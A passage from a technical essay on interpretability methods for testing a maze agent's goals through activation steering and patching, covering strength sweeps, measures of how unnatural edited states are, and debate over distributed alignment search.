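Vectors also tend to transfer poorly to contexts unlike the ones they came from, according to the overview in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) treats this as a shift in the dose-response curve between two contexts. It borrows two terms from pharmacology: potency, which is higher when an effect needs less strength, and efficacy, which is how large the effect can become. Suppose an edit of a given strength redirects an agent in 70 percent of small mazes but only 30 percent of large ones. The large mazes may need a stronger edit, or the agent may respond less there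 at any strength. Only testing the full range of strengths in both kinds of maze can tell these apart.

### Measuring strength in natural units

A raw strength such as 4 means little by itself, because activation vectors differ in length between layers and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses strength as a fraction of the current activation's length and sweeps it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This makes settings easier to compare, but it doesn't show how unusual the edited value is. If activation vectors have a length of 100 but a standard deviation of only 1 along the edited direction, an edit with a strength of 0.1 moves the state by ten standard deviations.

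For a goal test, it is better to measure strength against the feature's natural spread. Let v̂ be the edited direction scaled to length 1, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reading v̂ · h across natural states with the reward in the same place. The edited state is then

h + zσv̂,

where z is the strength in standard deviations. If the reading averages 2 with the reward at A and 8 with it at B, and σ is 2, the natural change from A to B is z = 3. An edit with z = 12 moves the reading four times as far as really moving the reward would. The same comparison with natural peaks would show how strong the +5.5 edit to the maze agent was.

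Even at a strength within the natural range, an edit that moves activations in a straight line can push them off a curved manifold. For this reason, some methods follow the curve or use a generative model of activations.

### An invented sweep

The table shows invented results, as percentages, for an agent tested in 200 mazes. At a junction, different moves lead to A, B and the top-right corner. Competence is the share of winding corridors without forks that the agent completes. A and B are both beyond the far end of each corridor, so moving the reward from one to the other shouldn't change the agent's route. The experimenter repeats every test with random directions of equal length.

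| Strength (z) | Turns toward B | Completes corridor | Turns toward B, random direction | Completes corridor, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99 | 3 | 99 |
| 1 | 6 | 99 | 3 | 99 |
| 2 | 34 | 98 | 4 | 99 |
| 3 | 72 | 97 | 4 | 98 |
| 4 | 79 | 91 | 5 | 96 |
| 6 | 85 | 62 | 11 | 84 |
| 8 | 51 | 24 | 17 | 47 |
| 12 | 22 | 3 | 20 | 8 |

Up to strength 3, the edit changes where the agent turns and almost nothing else. Between 4 and 6, turns toward B rise by another 6 points, but corridor completion falls by 29. An experimenter who looked only at turns would choose strength 6, where the agent often can't get through a simple corridor. At strength 12, the steering vector and the random directions produce nearly the same result, close to the 20 percent expected from choosing among five actions at random, so the content of the vector no longer matters.

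The competence test has to be hard enough to reveal damage. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) steered models toward one task and scored them on 11 tasks. Performance barely fell on broad tasks, such as following general instructions, but could fall much more on narrow, specialized ones. Similarly, a maze agent may still avoid walls after an edit that ruins its ability to follow a long route.

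Edits in random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbance alone. In Lindsey's experiment, random vectors had to be as long as a word vector at strength 8 before the model reported any injection, and even at that length it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. But a random direction is an imperfect control for a steering vector, because it may lie mostly along directions in which natural states hardly vary or which later layers ignore. A useful second control is the difference between the network's activations on two groups of mazes with the reward in the same place, scaled to the length of the steering vector.

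Reversing the vector is another useful check. Lindsey found that the negatives of word vectors were about as effective as the originals at making the model report an injection, though the words it named had no clear pattern. If a reversed vector also sends the maze agent to B, the original doesn't work by recording B. Lindsey also injected the word vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and they didn't produce more "yes" answers. The equivalent check for the maze agent is to test the vector in mirrored mazes, in case it just makes the agent turn right.

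### Tuning without deciding the result

An experimenter who tries many settings and reports the best one will overstate the effect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Llama model at 8 layers and 9 strengths, or 72 settings. If an edit redirected an agent 20 percent of the time at all 72 settings, and the experimenter tested each setting on a separate set of 100 mazes, the measured rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the highest would typically be about 30 percent.

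That paper reports strengths 7 to 10 for Llama, after requiring that at least 5 percent of answers were coherent at every layer and that peak detection was at least 25 percent. The first requirement is very lenient, and the second selects strengths by the outcome under study. This is a sensible way to find a range worth studying, but detection rates in that range probably overestimate the rates in new trials.

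Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, avoided much of this problem by choosing the layer and strength of the edit on one set of texts and measuring accuracy on another with no candidate words in common. They injected a word's vector at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which position had changed, if any. Average accuracy was 54 percent for a Qwen model, 44 percent for Llama and 66 percent for Gemma, compared with 10 percent for guessing a position. With random directions of equal length, accuracy stayed below 10 percent. These figures don't apply to concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy during tuning.

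In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the rate at which models reported injections varied by concept. It was at least 32 percent for 242 of the 500 concepts tested and lower for the rest. A strength that looks right on average may therefore be wrong for the record that a goal test edits.

Separate cases remove the part of a result that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from a hidden pathway. In the ReLU network, the edit would change every new copy of the case 1 state through the same hidden unit. A search for the strength that produces the predicted behavior can rely on such a pathway, as Liu and Chen's optimizer did. The experimenter should therefore choose the strength for a goal test without looking at how often the agent goes to B.

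Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. Below that, they suggest choosing the strength that produces the most of the target concept within a set limit on lost quality. This suits someone who wants to control a model. A goal test can keep both limits, but it should choose the strength that matches the natural change from A to B, which is z = 3 in the invented sweep. Probes at later layers can check whether the new location reached them.

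The experimenter could also tune the strength on a fact whose effect doesn't depend on the disputed goal. For example, they could write a wall across an open corridor into the agent's world state and find the weakest strength, in natural standard deviations, at which the agent reliably stops trying to pass. A competent agent should stop whether it is heading for the cheese or the corner, so this method doesn't favor either hypothesis. The result is only a starting point, because the cheese record may need a different strength.

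The experimenter should fix the strength before the final test, run that test on new mazes, and publish the results for every strength tested. If the agent goes to B across a wide range of strengths that leave its competence intact, the result doesn't depend on one lucky setting. If it goes to B only at strengths where its competence has collapsed, the edit has probably disrupted the agent, and reaching B is poor evidence of what it was heading for.

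## Measuring how unnatural an edited state is

Matching an edit's strength to the natural change from A to B puts one reading in its usual range, but doesn't control how that reading fits with the rest of the vector. The edited state may still be unlike anything the network produces on real inputs. Several formulas measure how unnatural a state is, but each misses some kinds of unnatural state.

### Two copies that normally agree

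Suppose a layer stores the reward's position along a corridor in two activations. Across natural states, each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Both are near −1.5 when the reward is at A and near 1.5 when it is at B. Changing only the first activation from its A value to its B value turns (−1.5, −1.5) into (1.5, −1.5). Each value is ordinary by itself, but the two activations now indicate different positions.

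The simplest measure is the vector's length, ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_d²), which can show that an edit is far too large. In the toy maze, the natural vectors with an open corridor have a length of 1.4, while (−9, 10, 1) has a length of 13.5. But (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both have a length of 2.1, so length can't reveal the conflict.

Cosine similarity can also mislead, because an unnatural edited state can be more similar to its original than two natural states are to each other. Suppose all natural states share a component of length 100 and differ only by components of length 5, which are perpendicular to the shared component and to each other. Two natural states then have a similarity of 0.9975. If an edit adds a component of length 5 in a direction where no natural state has one, the edited state has a similarity of 0.9988 to its original.

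*Mahalanobis distance* takes the correlation into account. Its formula is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average natural state and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. As *HOLE* (2025) notes, this equals ordinary distance after a rescaling that gives every direction the same spread. In the example, natural states have a variance of 1.9 along the direction in which the copies agree and only 0.1 along the direction in which they differ. Both edited pairs have a squared length of 4.5, so the distance is √(4.5/1.9) ≈ 1.5 for (1.5, 1.5) and √(4.5/0.1) ≈ 6.7 for (1.5, −1.5). If the natural states follow a normal distribution, about 31 percent of them are farther out than the agreeing pair, but fewer than one in a billion are farther out than the conflicting pair.

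The maze layer has 32,768 activations, so the experimenter would need more than 32,768 natural states to estimate a Σ that has an inverse. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), which uses Mahalanobis distance to detect unfamiliar states in control agents, solves this by adding a constant λ to each diagonal entry of Σ. If λ is too large, it hides the conflict the experimenter is looking for. With λ = 1, the conflicting pair's distance falls from 6.7 to 2.0, while the agreeing pair's falls only from 1.5 to 1.2.

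An unusually small Mahalanobis distance can also be a warning that an edited state is unnatural. If natural states are normally distributed in 512 dimensions, nearly all of them have a distance from their mean close to √512, or about 23. The mean itself has a distance of 0, which makes it extremely unusual as a state. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes replacing activations with their average over many samples as a way to keep an edit within valid states, but that average may be unlike any of the states that went into it.

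The same problem arises when natural states form separate clusters. If the reward is only ever at A or B, the pair (0, 0) never occurs, yet its distance is 0. Fitting μ and Σ only to states with the reward at B fixes this. *MahaVar* (2026) describes such class-specific distances and a relative version that compares them with the distance computed from all natural states together. The relative version is less suitable here because the comparison partly cancels any component that is unusual for every class.

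### A baseline for the intended world

An edited state's distance from natural states means little until the experimenter knows what distances are normal for natural states. If an edit is meant to move the reward to B, the experimenter should compare the edited state with natural states in which the reward really is at B. The experimenter splits these natural states into a reference set and a held-out set, then measures how far the edited state and each held-out state are from the reference set. An edited state that is farther away than 199 of 200 held-out states is clearly unusual. The split is necessary because a state in the reference set is its own nearest neighbor, at a distance of 0.

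If the reference set contained natural states of every kind, an edit of strength zero would pass perfectly, because the state would still be a natural one for A. The reference states should also match the edited state in their walls and agent position. Otherwise they will vary so much that an edit could damage the record of the walls and still fall within their spread.

An impossible world has no natural states to compare an edited state with. For an unreachable Othello board, the experimenter could instead measure the distance between the activation vectors of pairs of reachable boards that differ by one disc. If the unreachable board differs from a reachable board by one disc, their activation vectors should be a similar distance apart.

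### Curves and clusters

A single covariance matrix describes a curved manifold poorly. *Local PCA distance* instead approximates the manifold with many small flat planes. For each natural state xᵢ, the experimenter takes its nearest neighbors and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which they vary most. Grant and colleagues keep enough directions to cover 95 percent of the local variance. If Pᵢ is the projection onto those directions, the distance is

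D(h) = minᵢ ‖(I − Pᵢ)(h − xᵢ)‖,

the length of whatever part of h lies outside the closest plane.

In the example with two copies, the direction in which they agree accounts for exactly 95 percent of the total variance. A single linear subspace fitted to all the states would therefore be only the line on which the copies are equal.

| Edited pair | Length | Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the line |
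|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5), copies agree | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5), copies conflict | 2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| (6, 6), copies agree but are four times too strong | 8.5 | 6.2 | 0 |

If natural states lie on a straight segment, the tangent line extends past both ends, so an edit that overshoots along that line still gets a perfect score. Taking the minimum over all tangent planes makes this worse on a curve. If natural states lie on a circle, every point outside it is on some tangent line, so an edit could overshoot by any amount and still score close to zero. The formula in Grant and colleagues has this flaw, although their description in words refers only to the plane at the nearest natural state. Using only that plane gives the right answer for a circle but still doesn't detect an overshoot past the end of a straight segment.

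*Local reconstruction error* tests how well a weighted sum of nearby natural states can reproduce the edited state. It is the smallest value of

‖h − Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ‖,

where the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Grant and colleagues describe the result as a convex combination, but their formula allows negative weights. Two neighbors at 0.9 and 1.0 on a line can then reproduce a state at 10, with weights of −90 and 91. Their formula includes a small penalty that discourages such weights. Ruling out negative weights altogether would correctly give an error of 9.

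Even without negative weights, this measure misses gaps. In the hand-built ReLU network, the midpoint between the two class-A states has a reconstruction error of 0, although the network assigns it to class B.

*Kernel density* can detect gaps. It places a small bump on each of n natural states and adds up the bumps at h. Leaving out a constant factor, the density is

p(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖h − xᵢ‖² / 2b²),

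where b is the width of the bumps. Grant and colleagues report the negative logarithm, so higher values mean less natural states. Suppose half the natural states are at −1.5 and half at 1.5, with none between. With b = 0.3, the density at 0 is less than a hundred-thousandth of the density at either place. With b = 1.5, it is 0.61 at 0 and only 0.57 at the real places, so the midpoint looks more natural than any state the network produces. In hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of the sum tends to come from the closest natural state, and the measure becomes little more than the distance to that state.

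### Comparing whole sets of states

*Earth mover's distance* compares a set of edited states with a set of natural ones. If each set has N states, it is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing them:

(1/N) minπ Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥπ(i)‖,

where ĥ is an edited state and π is a pairing. This can show that edited states cluster too tightly or miss part of the natural range, even if each one looks normal.

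The earth mover's distance between edited and natural states can't show whether an edit produced the right state in each case. Suppose an edit moves the reward to B in a hundred mazes but also opens every closed corridor and closes every open one. If half the corridors were originally open, the edited set could match the natural set exactly, giving a distance of 0, even though the edit damaged the corridor record in every maze.

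The baseline also isn't zero, because two samples of natural states always differ. If states vary equally in 512 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, random pairs are about 32 apart, and the best pairing between two samples of a thousand states isn't much closer. Shifting one sample by five standard deviations along a single direction raises the distance between random pairs only to about 32.4, so an experimenter worried about one direction should measure the distance along it separately.

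### What common editing methods do

Grant and colleagues used earth mover's distance to test three editing methods on language models. They compared natural states first with the edited states, then with the natural states that the edits were meant to imitate.

They first added differences between averages in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, copying an earlier experiment on how models link entities to their attributes. They did this at every layer, using 100 contexts and four token positions. Second, they encoded and decoded 2,000 vectors from layer 25 of the same model with a sparse autoencoder. Third, they tested Distributed Alignment Search on 1,000 vectors from a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. This method learns a change of coordinates that puts the fact of interest in certain coordinates, then copies those coordinates from one run to another.

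In all three cases, the edited states were farther from the natural ones than the baseline. This was true even of the edits that used averages and learned coordinates, which change behavior accurately. Grant and colleagues were careful not to conclude that the methods or their findings are invalid. They also noticed that, for differences of averages, the measured distance didn't always match how separate the two sets looked in a plot. The two can differ because a plot shows only two dimensions, while the distance uses all of them.

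In the autoencoder result, the experimenters hadn't changed any feature, so the departure came entirely from imperfect reconstruction. Replacing a state with a decoded one therefore adds an error on top of the intended edit. To avoid this, an experimenter can decode the features before and after the change and add only the difference to the original state.

How serious this error looks depends on what it is compared with. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured how much reconstruction errors changed the model's next-word predictions. The effect no longer looked abnormally large when they used an improved set of comparison directions.

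### Why distance doesn't predict harm

Networks respond much more to changes in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer of Gemma-2-9B toward various directions without changing their length, and measured the change near the output. Rotations had almost no effect until they passed a threshold. In one version, the network responded about 70 times as strongly to the direction with the most effect as to the one with the least. Two edits of equal size can therefore have very different effects, and a check of vector length would pass both.

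According to *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), a language model's outputs were more sensitive to the difference between two real activation vectors than to random directions, even when these had the same covariance as real activations. This held from layer 3 onward. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) similarly found that GPT-2 responded more to changes toward combinations of autoencoder features than to changes toward random points drawn from the distribution of its activations. So edits may affect the output most when they resemble differences between real activations, and an edit in an unnatural direction may have little effect.

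Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested mixtures of two meaningful directions, such as wealth and gender. For two equally sensitive directions, their typical result implies that an even mixture must move about 5 percent farther than either direction alone to cross the threshold. The pattern appeared in all six models they tested, but it is small next to the 70-fold range. They interpret it as a sign that networks correct errors while preserving meaningful features, though they acknowledge that the networks may instead be mapping slightly unnatural states back toward the manifold. An experimenter can look for such repair by measuring, at each later layer, the edited state's distance relative to natural states at that layer.

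The effect of an edit also depends on its token position. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that replacing activations with their average at the line break after the answer disrupted the model's stated confidence, while doing the same at the next token had no comparable effect.

Distance can still be useful. Grant and colleagues trained 30 alignments on small synthetic classifiers and tested each on classes it hadn't trained on. Earth mover's distance on the training classes explained 73 percent of the variation in test accuracy, which fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance. But the alignments came from three training methods, some of which penalized unnatural states, so the method could have affected both the distance and the accuracy.

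### An algorithm for harmless departures

Grant and colleagues propose an algorithm that tests a departure's effect instead of judging it by size. It treats a departure as harmless if it lies in the behavioral null-space. For an edited state ĥ, the steps are:

1. Find the nearest natural states of the intended class and fit a local PCA plane to them.
2. Project ĥ onto that plane. The departure v is ĥ minus its projection.
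3. Add v to each natural state x in an evaluation set and measure ‖ψ(x + v) − ψ(x)‖, where ψ is the rest of the network.
4. Call v harmless if the largest change is no more than a chosen tolerance.

In their ReLU network, the result depends heavily on the evaluation set and on what ψ measures. The plane for class A is the line through its two natural states, and both edited states project to the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The departure from the line is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) in case 1, where the edit activated the hidden unit, and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) in case 2.

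If ψ is the score, adding the case 1 departure changes it by 0.5 for one of the class-A states, so a strict tolerance correctly gives "harmful". But if the evaluation set contains only class-B states, the score doesn't change. If ψ is the predicted class, the case 1 departure doesn't change it for any of the four natural states, while the case 2 departure turns a class-B state into class A, so the algorithm accepts the edit that used the hidden unit and rejects the one that didn't.

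This happens because the algorithm never adds the departure to the projected state. Adding the case 1 departure to that state raises the score from 0 to 0.5 and changes the class. Including the projected state in the evaluation set would catch this.

A second gap is that the projection keeps everything in the plane. In the example with two copies, a plane fitted to all the states gives v = 0 for the pair (6, 6), so the algorithm would classify the edit as harmless even if its excessive strength completely changed the agent's behavior.

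Grant and colleagues emphasize the blind spot of untested contexts. In the version of the network with a third class, the case 1 departure changes no natural state's class when the context number is 0 or 0.5, but it turns a class-A state into class C when the number is 1. Testing only the first two contexts would miss this dormant change.

### Testing the measures on planted pathways

Liu and Chen could check these measures directly because they knew which edits relied on their planted pathways. They considered only edits that produced the intended answer. The second column of the table gives the probability that a measure rated an edit that succeeded through a planted pathway as more suspicious than a genuine success, as a range across models and tasks, where random guessing would give 0.5. The first column comes from a small synthetic network and gives the share of harmless null-space departures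 that each measure flagged with its threshold set to catch 90 percent of harmful ones.

| Measure | Harmless departures flagged (%) | Detection among successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 94.8 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.6 | 0.28–0.82 |
| Local PCA distance | 93.2 | 0.20–0.62 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm | 4.0 | 0.23–0.87 |
| Limiting later units to natural ranges | 0.0 | 0.39–1.00 |

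In many settings, edits that worked through a planted pathway stayed closer to natural states than edits that worked through the model's real mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that when a pathway favors the intended answer, a small, ordinary-looking change is enough to alter the decision, while the real mechanism often needs a larger one. Selecting edits that work and stay close to natural states could therefore favor those that use the planted pathway. The algorithm did well on the synthetic network but was inconsistent on language models.

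Measuring distance in later layers helped more. When a planted pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, this measure separated edits that relied mainly on the pathway from other edits with a score of 0.86 to 0.99 across all edits, including failures. Among successful edits, the score was 0.57 to 0.94. A later layer may be in an unusual state even if that state did not determine the answer.

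### Checking what the edited state does

The most successful measure in the table tests whether the unusual activity matters to the decision. Liu and Chen recorded each later unit's range in natural runs that gave the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end. They then repeated the edited run with every unit limited to its range. If m is the original margin between the two answers, m′ is the margin with the limits, and M is a typical natural margin, the reliance on unusual activity is (m − m′)/M, or zero if the margin grows. For example, if the margin falls from 3 to 0.5 and a typical margin is 2.5, the reliance is 1, or one full typical margin.

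A simpler check is to list the units that fire after the edit but almost never fire naturally, and switch them off. This would catch the hidden unit in the ReLU network, but not a pathway that drives ordinary units to unusually high activations. For planted pathways of that kind, switching off rarely active units scored 0.51 to 0.77, while limiting every unit to its usual range scored at least 0.82.

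Neither check works reliably when each unit stays within its range and only the combination is unnatural. For such combinations, limiting units to their ranges scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Projecting each later layer onto a plane through its 30 nearest natural states before limiting the units raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but the score was only 0.48 on one task with Qwen2.5-7B.

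Counting units outside their range would also produce false alarms. If the ranges leave out 0.2 percent of natural values, a network with 10,000 later units will have about 20 outside on an ordinary input, so the count for edited states should be compared with the count for held-out natural ones. Limiting units can also cause later layers to compensate, so the lost margin is an imperfect estimate. Liu and Chen limited only neurons at the last position in the text, so their test would miss a pathway through attention or another position.

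In a goal test, the experimenter should also check that the edit preserved the facts it wasn't meant to change. Probes can read the walls, the open corridors and the agent's position from the edited run, and the experimenter can compare their error rates with those on real mazes with the reward at B. If a corridor probe is right 97 percent of the time on the real mazes but 75 percent after the edit, the edit has probably damaged the network's record of the corridors or made it unreadable to the probe. In either case, a wrong turn is weak evidence about the agent's goal.

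The experimenter should take these readings at later layers as well as the edited one. In the toy maze, a probe at the edited layer would still read the corridor correctly after the excessive edit (−9, 10, 1), because the corridor signal shrinks only at the later normalization. A probe also produces a reading for any vector, even an unnatural one, so the experimenter should check whether its confidence is within the range for natural states.

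Finally, the agent should keep abilities unrelated to the reward's location, as in the corridor test from the invented sweep. Suppose it steps out of a dead end with probability 0.98 whether the real reward is at A or at B, but only 0.80 after the edit. Over ten such steps, its chance of making no mistake falls from 82 percent to 11 percent, so it could easily fail to reach B even while heading for it.

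## Copying the edited state from a real input

An experimenter can patch in a state that the network produced in a second maze, where the reward really is at B, instead of constructing a state and measuring how unnatural it is. The patched vector then comes from a real run, but it may not fit the rest of the run being edited.

### Matched inputs, zeros, averages and noise

The second maze (the *source*) should match the first (the *base*) in everything except the reward's location. The table compares copying from the source with three simpler ways to replace the reward activations in the toy record (1, 0, 1), where the reward is at A and the corridor is open.

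| Replacement | Record afterwards | What it encodes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0, 1) | No reward anywhere |
| Averages over many mazes | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Half a reward in each place |
| Added noise, for example | (1.4, −0.7, 1) | Nothing that a real maze produces |
| Values from a matched maze | (0, 1, 1) | The reward at B |

Replacing the record with zeros or an average can help show whether the agent needs it. But testing the agent's goal requires predicting where the agent will go, and only a record copied from the matched maze provides a definite location to predict.

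Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. After each, they restored some activations from the original prompt to see which ones brought back the right answer. The first method added random noise to the key words' vectors, with three times those vectors' usual standard deviation. The second swapped the key words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower".

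The noise and swap versions gave different results for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Restoring a group of neighboring layers had a peak effect two to five times as large after noise as after a swap.

Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise disrupts the model's mechanism. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". On ordinary sentences, the attention heads that supply the name, called name movers, put 58 percent of their attention on the right name. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads worked as usual with the names' roles reversed. When they used noise instead of a swap, the heads split their attention, 26 percent on one name and 21 percent on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the name movers fully recovered the model's preference for the right name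 after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

They call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. They recommend matched inputs wherever possible. They have the same concern about noise as about any edit that gives later layers unfamiliar values, which would include replacing values with zeros or averages.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022 to test explanations of a network's computation, also replaces activations with values from real inputs. An explanation implies that some inputs are interchangeable at a given site. For instance, if a record holds only the reward's location, the network should behave the same when the experimenter replaces that record with one from any other maze with the reward in the same place. The experimenter makes the swaps that the explanation allows and measures how much of the network's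 performance remains. Each replacement is a value the network computes on a real input, so it is harder to attribute a drop in performance to unusual values. However, several swaps from different mazes can create a combination that no single maze produces. Mini and colleagues' resampled cheese channels were not quite interchangeable, since the agent's action sometimes changed even when the cheese was in the same place.

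### Conflicts with the rest of the run

After a whole-state patch, the vector at one site comes from the source, but other positions and earlier layers still carry information from the base. The network can then do something it would do on neither input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary". Both should end with "Mary". At the last word, GPT-2's activations carry a signal for which of those two name positions to ignore. When the researchers copied the entire vector at that word from one sentence to the other, the model answered "John" in 54.8 percent of cases, because the copied signal made later heads ignore the position where Mary now stood.

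The conflict was deliberate in that experiment, but in a goal test it could make the results misleading. Suppose an agent records the reward's location relative to itself, as "three squares to the right". A vector copied from a maze where the agent stood on a different square would send the agent to a place that is neither A nor B. The agent should therefore be on the same square in both mazes.

A mixed run can also overshoot the effect of replacing the whole input. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copied states between positive and negative movie reviews in the language model Pythia-410m. Copying the whole vectors at just two words, the adjective and the verb, moved the model's answer about a fifth further than replacing the entire review. This happened in only one of the seven models they tested.

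Copying several layers together reduces the conflict because the old information can't re-enter between them. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring neighboring layers together was usually at least 20 percent larger than the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. They suggest this is because the old information is blocked and because the layers may jointly do something that none does alone. Given the second possibility, the result describes the group rather than any single layer.

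### What a complete swap leaves untested

Copying enough activations removes the conflicts, but it also removes most of the information the test could provide. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when every path from the input to the output passes through the copied activations, the patched run gives exactly the source run's output, because everything downstream receives the same numbers. So copying all 128 channels of the maze agent's middle layer is no more informative than moving the real cheese. It can't show which record mattered, or rule out other goals that produce the same moves in the source maze.

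A useful patch therefore has to be small enough to single out one record, yet large enough that the unedited activations don't overrule it.

Copying also requires a real input that represents the edited world, and no such input exists if that world is impossible. An experimenter could give Othello-GPT an illegal list of moves and record the resulting state, but the network never trained on such lists, so the state wouldn't be natural in the sense used here. The same is true if an agent that trained with one piece of cheese is given an image with two.

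Even some possible worlds fall outside the training distribution. To test whether the maze agent heads for the cheese or the top-right corner, the experimenter has to put B outside the region where the cheese lay during training. The source vector then comes from a real run, but on an unfamiliar kind of maze. Copying guarantees that the network can produce the vector, but training may not have prepared later layers to use it. This is another reason to keep only the mazes in which the agent goes to real cheese at B.

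### Learning which part to copy

Whole-state patching copies every fact that the site encodes. To copy only one, the experimenter can patch along a single direction. If b is the base vector, s the source vector and v a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

b + (v·s − v·b)v.

Patching along v replaces the base's component along v with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. In the toy maze, let the base b be (1, 0, 1) and the source s be (0, 1, 0), which has the reward at B and the corridor closed. Patching along (−1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (0, 1, 1), so the reward moves to B but the corridor stays open.

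In a real network, the experimenter doesn't know v in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it. The experimenter chooses a site and writes down a simple causal model, such as "the reward's location determines the next step". For many pairs of inputs, they work out what this model predicts when the reward's location is replaced with the source input's. They then patch along a trial direction and adjust that direction by gradient descent to make the network's outputs match the predictions, with the network's weights fixed. The share of pairs on which the outputs match is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. For a fact that needs more than one dimension, DAS learns several perpendicular directions.

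DAS can find a fact that no single component holds. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) used it to find where GPT-2 records the order of the two names. A direction trained on any single attention head in the relevant layer had an accuracy of 0 percent, while one trained on the layer's combined attention output reached about 48 percent.

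Training v until the agent goes to B uses the goal hypothesis to choose the target behavior, so the agent's arrival at B is weak evidence for that hypothesis. The direction might also copy the source's next move instead of the reward's location. To tell which it copies, the experimenter can use a source maze where the route to B starts with a step up and a base maze where it starts with a step right. If the edited agent steps right in the base maze, the direction has copied the location.

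### A three-unit network with a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show that a learned direction can have the intended effect through a hidden pathway they call dormant. In their example, a network turns an input x into three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output is always x. The output comes entirely from the third unit, because the first doesn't affect the output and the second, which could, is 0 for every input.

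The table shows the results of copying from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. Makelov and colleagues discuss the copies along the third unit and along the first two together. The other rows use the same formula.

| Direction copied | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
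| Natural change, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Output weights, (0, 2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| Halfway between the natural change and the output weights | (3.0, 2.5, 4.3) | 9.3 |

Copying the state along a direction that combines the first two units gives the right output, although neither unit carries the signal to the output. The first unit differs between the two runs, so the patch adds a multiple of the whole direction, which also raises the second unit from 0 to 2.

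Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, at a layer of ordinary units that earlier work had found unimportant for choosing between the names. A matrix compresses the layer's 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions can't affect the output. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. At 100 percent, the model has no preference.

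| Site | Learned direction | Direction without its unread part | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of units | 46.7 | 13.5 | −8 |
| Main vector at the last word | 140.7 | 127.5 | 123.6 |

In the layer of units, most of the learned direction's effect came from a part that later computation can't read, and copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the original answer. A second direction was learned in the main vector, to which every layer at that word adds its output. Removing the part of this direction that the name movers can't read made little difference, and the researchers regard the direction as faithful to the model's computation.

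They also found an effective direction in the layer of units after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one there can't be good evidence of what training stored. They recommend running DAS at bottlenecks such as the main vector, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and checking the mechanism as well as the final answer.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

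Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about distributed representations. They argue that Makelov and colleagues' test, which removes the unread part of a direction, can reject a good explanation. In the three-unit network, removing the unread part of the third unit's direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so the test would reject the only unit that carries the signal.

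That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss, although they claim in a footnote that this would make the loss larger. The rescaled remainder, which Makelov and colleagues' code uses, is the direction of the output weights, and the table gives exactly 5 for that direction. Even with rescaling, the test can't separate the misleading direction from the faithful one in this tiny network. The output depends on only one direction, so both leave the same remainder and both pass. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps two fifths of its effect and looks better than the faithful one. The test would have much more information in a real layer, though, because the output there depends on hundreds of directions.

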